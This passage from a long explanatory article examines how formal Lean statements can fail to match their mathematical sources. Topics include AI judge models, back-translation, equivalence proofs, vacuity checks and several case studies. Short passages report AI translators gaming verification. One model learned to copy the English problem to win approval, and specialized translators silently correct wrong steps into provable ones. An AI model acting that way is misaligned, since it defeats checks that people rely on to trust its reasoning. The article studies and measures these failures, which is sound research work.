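|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A one-line statement | 13 million lines generated for the proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | Over 250,000 lines imported by the file with the statement |
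| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib | None (the code only states the conjecture) |

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib already defines. The hard part for Buzzard was compiling the proof, because his own computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

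The statement of the classification, by contrast, has to list every finite simple group, including the 26 "sporadic" ones that belong to no infinite family, and most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. Axiom Math's version takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Step 3 can't remove those definitions, because a library that no person has reviewed is no more trustworthy than the project itself. Following the dependencies still cuts 250,000 lines to 5,600, or about 2%, but checking those at a line a minute (an invented rate) would take more than 90 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, so the main evidence that the definitions are correct is the proof itself.

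The code for the Hodge conjecture, a prize problem in algebraic geometry, provides no such evidence because it contains no proof. The code is a proposed addition to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of problems stated in Lean. It is so long because Mathlib lacks several ingredients, such as the "cycle class map" that the conjecture is about. If reviewers added those to Mathlib, the next person to state a related theorem could skip most of the reading. An expert's time is therefore better spent reviewing shared definitions than one project's private copies.

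### Lean code that proves a different theorem

OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows why step 1 matters. Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems in the release come with Lean code, and that for around 38 of them (about 13%) the code does not state the main theorem of the paper.

Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality in commutative algebra open since 1960, in all dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that a ring's multiplicity, a measure of how badly behaved the ring is, cannot go down when one passes to a larger ring of a suitable kind. But the headline theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement". The file is in a folder of Comparator challenges, and the mismatch would not make Comparator reject it, but a pass would certify only the corollary.

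OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were still incomplete. But readers can easily mistake "comes with Lean code" for "checked in Lean". A commenter on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

Buzzard writes that "around 45%" of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, and later refers to 290 theorems that have it. He does not reconcile the count of papers with the count of theorems. The 38 are among the 290. This does not confirm the other 252 or so, because the count concerns only whether the code states the main theorem at all. Buzzard says that for many of the papers nobody has yet gone through the full set of questions he recommends, though he has no reason to expect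 failures.

*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* reports that the proof library behind OpenAI's Lean development contains no `sorry`, no `native_decide` and no added axioms. A library can meet all three conditions and still prove only a corollary, so the quality of the code doesn't establish which result was proved either.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

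In the cases so far, experts agreed on the correct statement of the theorem, and the question was whether the code matched it. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, announced in late October 2026, is harder to judge because the right definition is still a research question. Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the strong nuclear force, and physicists have calculated with them for decades. Proving that one exists means constructing a mathematical object with certain properties, and somebody has to decide which properties are enough.

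No reviewed library could supply a definition of a quantum field theory. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, recommends PhysLean, a Lean library for physics, but jokes about its definition: "sorry, we do not have that definition yet."

The usual reference is the official description of the Millennium Prize problem by Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. It asks for a theory that satisfies axioms at least as strong as the standard ones for quantum fields. It also asks for more specific links to Yang–Mills theory. The new theory has to contain quantum versions of the quantities that physicists build from the Yang–Mills field, and these have to behave at very short distances as the usual calculations predict. (The prize also requires a proof of the "mass gap", a separate claim about the lightest particle.)

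The specific links matter because the general axioms allow too much. *Formalization of QFT* describes a Lean proof that the free field in four dimensions satisfies one version of them. The free field describes particles that never affect one another, so it is useless as a theory of the strong force. Yet it would be enough to prove an existence theorem stated as "there is a four-dimensional theory that satisfies these axioms". A definition of existence based on the axioms alone would therefore be weak, like the postcondition for Max.

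OpenAI did start from Yang–Mills theory. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) describes its result as a continuum limit that builds in part on earlier work by Tadeusz Bałaban. In such a construction, mathematicians define the theory on a grid of points and then shrink the spacing towards zero. Starting from the right grid doesn't guarantee that the limit is the right theory, so the formal theorem has to include enough properties of the limit to identify it.

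A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 25 November that checking the formal proof was the easy part, since a computer does it. They wrote that the hard question for a problem like this one is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then formulated stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

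So the construction was right, but the theorem proved too little about it. Fixing that required a better specification of what the construction had to satisfy, which a closer reading of the proof would not have provided. The committee got this specification from people who had not written the proof. One committee member, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the prize description long before OpenAI attempted the problem. The statement of 25 November does not describe the gap or the stronger tests, so we can't tell from it whether the original theorem had the weakness that the free field illustrates or a different one.

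The check took several weeks. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reports that they kept the proof private in the meantime, which angered some mathematicians, and published the Lean version on 10 November. In their later statement, they argued that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile because a proof can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. They also accepted that the physics community should set any policy of delay, not the group that applies it. Until the community has discussed one, they will release what they receive without waiting. The rest of OpenAI's material was released on 25 November, with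 each item marked as unassessed and accompanied by the problems the committee already knew about.

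## Comparing a formal statement with its source, by reader or by model

Once the definitions behind a theorem are known, someone has to decide whether the formal statement is faithful, that is, whether it means the same thing as its informal source. This can be hard even when the statement is short. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate a textbook's claim that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's Lean version has two main hypotheses: AB is in the set whenever A and B are, and A⁻¹ is in the set whenever A is.

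The Lean statement is false, although it looks like a word-for-word translation. Mathlib sets A⁻¹ to the zero matrix when A has no inverse, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets both hypotheses without containing the identity. Three human reviewers graded the statement's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

There are four common ways to judge faithfulness:

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to get wrong |
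|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | A person who knows the mathematics and Lean's conventions | Misses edge cases such as 0 or the empty set |
| Direct verdict from a judge model | The source and the Lean code | Misses subtle changes, and rejects faithful statements in unusual forms |
| Back-translation into plain language | A model that translates without seeing the source, and a judge | Loses details of Lean's conventions on the way back |
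| Proof of equivalence to a reference | A formal statement already known to be faithful | Fails to recognize many faithful statements, and inherits errors in the reference |

### Mistakes that expert reviewers missed

The best evidence on how well careful experts match formal statements to their sources comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers in the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. Experienced Lean users on the team reviewed every statement for edge cases and missing hypotheses. The team then ran three AI audits on each file, two with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, and checked the findings itself.

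The audits found no significant problem for 32 of the 50 papers. For 11 papers (22%), they found mistakes in the formalization that the human reviewers had missed. Most of the statements were easy to formalize, since 36 of the 50 needed only definitions already in Mathlib. The audits may have missed mistakes too, though nobody has found any more since the release.

For the other 7 papers, the printed theorem was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive quantity from above by an expression containing log ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then 0, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. A literal translation would have been a false Lean statement, so Browning and colleagues aimed to formalize what the mathematicians had presumably meant, and asked them when this was unclear.

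For the audit, they prompted the models to compare the texts, try special cases and look for easy disproofs. Some of the 11 mistakes may therefore have been found by testing rather than reading.

Larger collections have also needed many corrections. According to Browning and colleagues, the Formal Conjectures repository held 3,604 formalized statements by 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. The ratio of about one fix for every seven statements is not an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and some errors are still undiscovered.

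The project's own paper counts differently. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, report 7,559 statements, including tests and other supporting material, and classify 291 fixes. They sort misformalizations into three levels, according to how good the informal statement was:

| Level | Type | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (the source is accurate and explicit) | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes how Lean groups a formula |
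| | Semantic | 103 | The formalizer forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| | Misrepresentation | 140 | The Lean version omits a hypothesis that the source states |
| Underspecified (the source is accurate but lacks detail) | Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" but leaves this out |
| Source (the source is not as intended) | Reporting | 15 | A later paper drops "at most" from a condition |
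| | Mathematical | 1 | The original problem contains a real error |

One semantic error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Mathlib gives every polynomial a coefficient of 0 for each power above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

Of the 291 fixes, 252 (87%) corrected translation errors. In those cases the source was clear, and a reader who knew Lean well enough could have found the mistake without being an expert on the problem. Errors in the source are harder for such a reader to find, because the formal statement matches the source.

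Only some misformalizations make a problem easier. Firsching and colleagues audited a fixed set of 100 statements and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Four were unprovable as written, seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as the intended problem, and three were weaker than the intended problem, so a proof could pass without solving it.

### How good judge models are

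A judge model costs far less than an expert and can grade thousands of statements. To measure how well judge models grade, Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had eight AI systems translate them into formal statements. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both graded it at least 9 out of 10.

They compared this rule with the majority view of three human reviewers on 59 translations by another system, Aristotle. The rule and the reviewers agreed on 54 (91.5%). The reviewers agreed with 44 of the rule's 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. Six of the rejected translations didn't compile. The judge models rejected the other seven, and the reviewers thought only four of those were wrong.

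Agreement with human reviewers is an imperfect measure, because the reviewers also disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of these translations. Zhang and colleagues also used Lean to show that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements elsewhere in the study.

Every system produced translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. The gap between the share that compiled and the share that the judges accepted was widest for the researchers' own agent, which could use Lean's error messages to repair its drafts. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Reviewers checked all 67 rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were unfaithful. Across versions of the agent with different tools, access to error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points on average,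 but nearly half of that gain came from translations that the judges rejected.

A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Suppose that a share e of the translations is unfaithful, and that the judge accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are correct is then

```
e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)
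```

Suppose a check accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones (m = f = 10%). If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, and about 4.5% of the translations it accepts are unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, those figures fall to 8% and 0.1%.

This may already be happening. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a later review found real translation errors in only four of them. Two AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, did that review, and the same procedure had missed about one error in six in an earlier test. Independently of the review, Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two members of each pair differently. In one pair, GPT-5.2 gave essentially identical translations a 10 and a 2.

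None of this measures how reliable a judge remains when the translator is trained to get its approval. The model in *FormaRL* that learned to copy the English problem into its answer shows how badly such training can go wrong. Even without it, model verdicts can fail on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues, quotes Lean users' reactions. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's account of one book, so it gives no error rate for the other 25.

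### Translating the statement back

A judge that sees the source and the Lean code together may read the source's meaning into the code. Back-translation is meant to prevent this. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Anna Mei and Michael Douglas give one model the Lean statement and its definitions, without the comments, and ask it to restate them in plain English. A second model compares the English with the original source. For a well-known formula about the gamma function, the first model's version begins by stating that, for any complex number z that is not an integer, Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π/sin(πz). It then lists the variables, constraints and symbols separately, which makes a missing condition easier to spot.

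The comments are removed because they often repeat the informal statement, and a model could copy them without reading the code. Using two models also guards against a single model detecting a discrepancy and ignoring it.

Even so, the method can miss a difference that is visible in the text. In the entry on Fresnel integrals, whose contradictory hypotheses back-translation did not catch, the source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, while the Lean version orders them by real part. A direct verdict missed this difference too.

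Back-translation can also hide a mistake that comes from Lean's conventions. A translator would probably render the matrix statement at the start of this section as "closed under products and inverses", which matches the textbook exactly. The mistake would show only if the translator also explained what Mathlib means by the inverse of a matrix that has none.

Bastounis and colleagues object that a back-translation has to be faithful too, so it moves the problem without solving it. Their objection holds if the aim is a guarantee, but a back-translation is still useful evidence, because a mistake gets through only if the second translation hides it or the judge overlooks it. The two models should be as different as possible, because independence matters here as it does for a program and its specification.

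### Proving that two statements are equivalent

If someone already has a faithful formal statement, a computer can compare a new one with it by trying to prove each from the other, without needing a model's opinion. But logical equivalence alone is far too weak a test. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both theorems, so each follows from the other, but neither is a faithful translation of the other.

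*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes BEq+, a procedure that checks whether two formal statements are equivalent by trying to prove each from the other. It uses a fixed set of simple proof steps and limits the use of library theorems, so that it can't prove the second statement from scratch. In a test on 3,752 translations that people had labelled as faithful or not, 98.0% of the translations for which BEq+ found an equivalence were faithful. But it found one for only 48.3% of the faithful translations, so a failure to find one is weak evidence of a mistake.

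The reference can also be wrong. ProofNet is a standard set of 371 undergraduate problems with Lean statements to compare against. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 (31.8%) of the published Lean 4 versions. When the reference is wrong, a faithful translation fails the comparison and one that repeats the mistake passes.

New theorems usually have no reference, but one substitute is to compare several translations of the same source with each other. Zhang and colleagues did this with statements that their judges had accepted, and established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs. Such agreement is more convincing if the translations come from different models or people.

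### Fewer wrong statements, more false alarms

Since these methods make different mistakes, Mei and Douglas combined four of them and flagged a statement if it failed any one. In the first, GPT-5.5 judges the statement directly. In the second, it judges a back-translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the third, a program turns the Lean formula into ordinary calculations and compares the two sides at sample points. The fourth is a vacuity check.

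They tested the combination on three datasets of statements labeled correct or incorrect: ProofNet, a dataset from Zhang and colleagues, and one drawn from their own formalization of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. The last has 182 correct statements and 289 incorrect ones, some of which they broke on purpose. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of accepted statements that were incorrect, and the second is the share of correct statements that the method flagged.

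| Method | Mei and Douglas's own dataset | Zhang and colleagues' dataset | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 16 statements at a time | 22.2% / 13.2% | 5.6% / 10.6% | 19.6% / 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 16 at a time | 35.2% / 11.0% | 15.7% / 8.2% | 26.0% / 2.5% |
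| LeanScorer (a model grades each part of the statement) | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |
| FormalAlign (a model trained to score alignment) | 42.1% / 75.8% | 35.3% / 63.3% | 80.0% / 97.5% |

The combined checks accepted the smallest share of incorrect statements on all three datasets. On Mei and Douglas's own dataset, the combined checks accepted 5 of the 289 incorrect statements, while GPT-5.5 alone accepted 28. They also wrongly flagged 82 of the 182 correct statements, while GPT-5.5 flagged 32. Mei and Douglas consider the extra false alarms acceptable for a library that other people will build on, because AI auditors and then human experts can recheck the flagged statements.

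The percentages depend on how many statements were wrong originally, which was 61% in their own dataset. If instead 100 in every 1,000 statements were wrong and each method's other rates stayed the same, about 0.35% of the statements accepted by the combined checks would be wrong, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5. But the combined checks would flag about 500 of the 1,000 statements, including roughly 400 correct ones. The results on their own dataset may also overstate how well the method works, because they developed it on that library and modelled the deliberate errors on past ones.

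Some of the apparent false alarms, however, were real defects. Experts reviewed the statements in Zhang and colleagues' dataset that were labelled "correct" but flagged by the combined checks, and confirmed defects in 61 of them, about two thirds. All 41 of the "correct" statements flagged by the numerical check had real defects. In RLM25, a collection of 617 statements from six research-level formalization projects, the experts confirmed 205 defects, 184 of them in the translation. Mismatches between formal and informal statements are therefore common in research-level projects as well as in quick AI translations.

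Many of the defects in Zhang and colleagues' dataset were in the informal source. One statement concerns a function f that is holomorphic on a neighbourhood of the closed unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claims that some constant C satisfies, for every m and every z in the disk,

```
| 1 − Σ (k = 0 to m) f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0)) |  ≤  C |z|^(m+1)
```

The numerical check found a counterexample, f(z) = eᶻ. With m = 1 the sum is 1 + z, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², or C ≥ 1/|z| when z is not 0. No constant can satisfy this as z approaches 0. With f(z)/f(0) in place of the first 1, the formula would be an ordinary estimate for a Taylor series. The judge models were all right to call the Lean version faithful, because it accurately translated the false claim.

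The numerical check can't handle many limits and infinite sums, and it samples only some points. If a Lean statement covers a smaller domain than its source, every sampled point will still pass.

### Translators that correct the source

A faithful translation of a false claim should be false. When people use Lean to check an AI system's reasoning, a translator that quietly fixes an error will let bad reasoning pass. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction and measure how often it happens.

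A language model altered each of 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems to make it wrong. Each translator formalized both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the prover could prove the translation of a wrong step, the translator had probably changed the step's meaning. Checks by other models suggested that 97.8% of the altered steps were wrong, so failed alterations can explain few of these cases.

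One of the altered steps assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and reaches the value 51 instead of the correct 45. Kimina, a model trained for autoformalization, declared x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean statement is vacuous and easy to prove. When Kimina translated the correct version, it correctly declared x as a real number.

All four specialized translators often silently corrected wrong steps. Goedel was the best of them at preserving correct steps but generally the worst at preserving errors. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made silent corrections much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because developers train specialized translators to produce statements that turn out to be provable.

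The test gives only a lower limit on unfaithfulness. The prover can fail to settle a statement, and some bad translators would pass. For example, a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score while discarding almost everything in the source.

### What the Navier–Stokes mismatches affect

A translator can replace the source's proof as well as its statement. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1 and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the proof factorized the polynomial wrongly. The model returned a valid proof with the right factorization, so the Lean check succeeded even though the original proof was wrong.

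Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, which OpenAI published as an ordinary paper together with a Lean version. They found that the two differ in Lemma 8.6. This lemma concerns smooth periodic functions of two variables with average 0. Write N for the derivative in a certain fixed direction, N⁻¹F for the function whose N-derivative is F, and ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value of G or any of its derivatives up to order r. The two versions are:

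```
Paper:  ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

The paper bounds the result using four extra derivatives of F, while the Lean version needs five. Both proofs break F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Undoing N can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3. These terms have a finite sum in two dimensions, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof needs five because it relies on a general lemma that uses up four derivatives after the one lost in undoing N, which leaves |k|^−4.

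A second mismatch is in the bound on a pressure term. The paper's bound uses one measure of the velocity's size, while the Lean bound also involves the velocity's rate of change. The two proofs use different arguments, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

Both mismatches are in intermediate steps. The kernel checked a complete proof built from the Lean versions of those steps, so the final theorem is still proved. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. An unfaithful lemma, like the oddly named function in the proof about primes, can't change what the final theorem means.

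The headline statement also has a better origin than most, because OpenAI's system didn't choose its own definition of success. OpenAI took the statement from the Formal Conjectures repository and, according to Firsching and colleagues, adapted only technical details such as imports and notation. The Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's reasoning, however. Someone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in new work has to check the paper's argument for it, because the Lean code proves only the five-derivative bound.

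The comparison was partly automatic. When Bastounis and colleagues directed GPT-6 Astra to each passage and told it they suspected a mismatch, it described the differences in about three minutes. Finding the passages in a long proof without a hint is much harder.

### Whether ambiguity makes faithful translation impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalization. They imagine a textbook with a computer-generated list of polynomials. For the polynomial numbered e, the textbook defines n to be the least natural number for which

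```
pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0
```

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. They argue that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the passage when r doesn't exist, so it has to find out whether r exists.

No algorithm can do this for every e once k is 9 or more. To confirm that a particular n works, an algorithm would have to show that an equation has no solutions, and no general method exists for that. Even if it could get the answer to every such question, it might have to check infinitely many values of n. Another version of the theorem extends the result to even harder problems, with no upper limit on their difficulty.

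The theorem is about a single procedure that must be right in every case, but individual cases can be easy. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 always works, which proves in one line that there is no n without a solution. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. The theorem rules out a translator that always gives the right answer, but it allows one that is right whenever it answers and refers uncertain cases to a person.

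More importantly, the result depends on requiring the translator to refuse when an object doesn't exist. The translator could instead write the hidden assumption into the formal statement: there is a least such n, and for r = 1/(n + 1) the identity holds. It can do this without knowing whether the statement is true, just as people stated the 1,642 open problems in Formal Conjectures in Lean without knowing the answers. Whoever tries to prove the statement then has to answer the hard question, as mathematicians normally expect.

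The fixes in Formal Conjectures suggest that ambiguity is a small part of the problem in practice. Of the 291 fixes, 252 corrected a bad translation of a clear source, and only 23 involved a source that was accurate but left something unstated. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect failure on ordinary statements, and the error rates measured on real translations are a better guide.

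The textbook example is still a useful warning about Lean's default values. Because the least element of an empty set is 0 in Lean, the identity can pass even if no suitable n exists. The matrix inverse in the first example went wrong for the same reason. Division by zero and subtraction of natural numbers can also go wrong this way; for natural numbers, Lean makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. A reader can list every such operation in a formal statement and check that the hypotheses rule out the cases in which Lean fills in a default value.

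## Testing whether a definition excludes and includes the right things

Hardware engineers ran into vacuous specifications in the 1990s. They wrote formal specifications of how a chip should behave, then used a program called a model checker to search a model of the chip for violations. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* quotes a report from IBM that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" in the first runs on a new hardware design.

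IBM's engineers wrote that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem, which could be in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of whatever the chip is connected to). The rate of vacuous passes therefore doesn't measure how many specifications were wrong.

### Replacing each part with its hardest value

Suppose the specification is that a grant eventually follows every request. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

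```
G (¬req ∨ F grant)
```

In the temporal logic formula G(request → F grant), G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment", so the formula requires every request to be granted eventually. A system that never sends a request satisfies this formula even if it has no way of granting one. A model checker reports a pass, just as it would for a system that works.

To detect such passes, an algorithm makes the specification harder and checks the system again:

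1. Confirm that the system satisfies the original formula.
2. Choose one part of the formula and count the negations it sits under.
3. If the count is even, replace the part with `false`. If it is odd, replace the part with `true`. Either way, this is the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy.
4. Check the system against the new formula. If it still passes, the chosen part made no difference to the original pass, which was therefore vacuous.
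5. Repeat for the other parts.

In the example, `grant` is under no negations, so it becomes `false`. Since `F false` can never hold, the formula reduces to `G ¬req`, or "no request is ever sent". A system that never sends requests passes this too, so its original pass was vacuous. The `req` part is under one negation, so it becomes `true`, which leaves `G F grant`, or "there is always another grant to come". The table gives the results for two systems. The second sends requests but ignores them when it decides what to grant.

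| Part replaced | What remains | No requests and no grants | Grants on a fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grant` | No request is ever sent | Passes, so the original pass was vacuous | Fails |
| `req` | There is always another grant to come | Fails | Passes, so the original pass was vacuous |

The system with the timetable may be what its designer wanted, so a flag from this algorithm needs an explanation but does not prove that anything is wrong. IBM's "always" may not hold for every flag that the general algorithm raises, because it came from experience with an earlier method that Armoni, Fix and colleagues call "quite limited" in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*.

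Armoni and colleagues also found formulas that the replacement rule handles badly. One is `G (p → p)`, which is true of every system and so constrains nothing. The first p is implicitly negated, because `p → p` means `¬p ∨ p`. Replacing only the first p gives "p always holds", and replacing only the second gives "p never holds". A system in which p is sometimes true and sometimes false fails both, so the algorithm reports no vacuity. Armoni and colleagues instead replace every occurrence of p with a new variable x, which may be true or false at each moment, and check whether the formula holds for all choices of x. This method detects the vacuity because `x → x` always holds, and it adds only one variable to the model.

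Both checks need a system. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, test the specification alone, and one of their examples is

```
G (busy → F grant) ∧ G (¬busy → F grant)
```

Suppose a specification says that a grant must eventually come if the system is busy, and also if it is not. The busy condition has no effect, so the specification is equivalent to `G F grant`. Fisman and colleagues prove that a specification contains a part like this exactly when every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously. A reviewer can therefore check an AI-written specification for such parts before any implementation exists.

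Vacuity can also come from the tests. If no test in a suite sends a request, the suite satisfies the original specification however the system handles requests. Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity. It means either that the system can never send a request or that the suite needs more tests.

### Looking for contradictions in Lean

A Lean theorem is vacuously true if nothing can satisfy its hypotheses, just as a rule about responding to requests is vacuously satisfied if no request ever comes. The most direct test is to try to derive `False` from the hypotheses, ignoring the conclusion. This doesn't require a proof of the theorem, so it can run as soon as someone has written the statement. The checker that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built for their audit of Lean benchmarks does this with two standard tactics, one for simplification and one for linear arithmetic. It can find the contradiction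 between x < 0 and x > 0, but failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent, because most contradictions in research mathematics take more than linear arithmetic to derive.

Better evidence comes from the opposite direction. If someone exhibits an object that meets all the hypotheses, they cannot contradict each other.

Once a proof exists, another test becomes possible. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a checker that replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, an opaque statement about which Lean knows nothing, and then compiles the old proof again. If it still compiles, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. For the theorem about a prime that equals 4, the test would look like this:

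```
opaque VacQ : Prop

example (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : VacQ := by
  subst h
  exact absurd hp (by norm_num)
```

The old proof works for `VacQ` as well as it did for "p is odd".

This test examines a proof, so it can miss a bad statement. If the hypotheses are contradictory but the proof never uses the contradiction, replacing the conclusion will break the proof and the checker will report nothing. This can also happen when the conclusion is two claims joined by "and", because the proof might split them and then derive a contradiction for each. `VacQ` can't be split, so the proof stops compiling at the first step.

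The checker also tries to prove each statement with `rfl`, which proves equalities that hold by definition, or with `simp`, which simplifies the statement. A statement that either one proves may be empty, or it may be an easy fact.

*Beyond LLM Judge* reports results for these vacuity checks separately from the other methods it combines them with. The checks flagged 39 statements in three datasets from other projects, 13 of which were already labelled incorrect in those datasets. Experts confirmed new defects in 5 more and judged the other 21 to be false alarms. Two of the three datasets came without proofs, so only the `rfl` and `simp` tests could run on them.

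In another test, Mei and Douglas planted impossible hypotheses in 20 of their own statements. Back-translation caught all 20, but the vacuity checks caught none, probably because those checks replace the conclusion of a finished proof and the altered statements had no finished proofs. A project that relied only on the vacuity checks would therefore discover a contradiction only after the proof was finished.

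Deleting a hypothesis can be a mistake even when no proof needs it. The library in *Beyond LLM Judge* contains the formula Γ(z)Γ(1 − z) = π/sin(πz), with the hypothesis that z is not an integer. The Lean proof does not use this hypothesis, because Lean's default values make both sides 0 when z is an integer, but the library includes it because the source states it.

### The zeros that no list could hold

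Mei and Douglas built the opaque-goal check because of one theorem, entry 7.13.5 in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. The entry concerns the Fresnel integral

```
C(z) = ∫₀ᶻ cos(πt²/2) dt
```

which has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The entry gives approximate formulas for the zeros far from the origin.

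The Lean version took a sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … of zeros and assumed two things about it:

- Every zero in the first quadrant is in the sequence.
- The real parts are strictly increasing.

Both look like ordinary ways of saying "list the zeros in order". Every judge model and trained scorer that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the theorem, and its proof compiled.

The contradiction comes from a symmetry of the zeros of C: if x + iy is a zero, then so is its mirror image in the diagonal, y + ix. (This holds because C(iz) = iC(z) and C takes complex conjugates to complex conjugates.) The entry's formulas describe zeros that approach the real axis far from the origin, so the real parts of their mirror images shrink towards 0. One of these mirror images must therefore have a smaller real part than z₀. The first assumption implies that it is in the sequence, which contradicts the second.

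The source orders the zeros by absolute value, but copying this order into Lean, as a judge that noticed the difference might have suggested, would not have repaired the theorem. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so no sequence that contains all the zeros can have strictly increasing absolute values either. The statement also has to exclude the mirror images, for example by requiring each zero's imaginary part to be smaller than its real part. A correction can match the source's wording more closely and still leave the theorem vacuous, so the vacuity test should be run again after every change.

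The check was designed around this theorem, so catching it is not evidence of how many others the check would catch. The case is better evidence about the other methods, because none of them had been adjusted to miss it.

### An audit of five benchmarks

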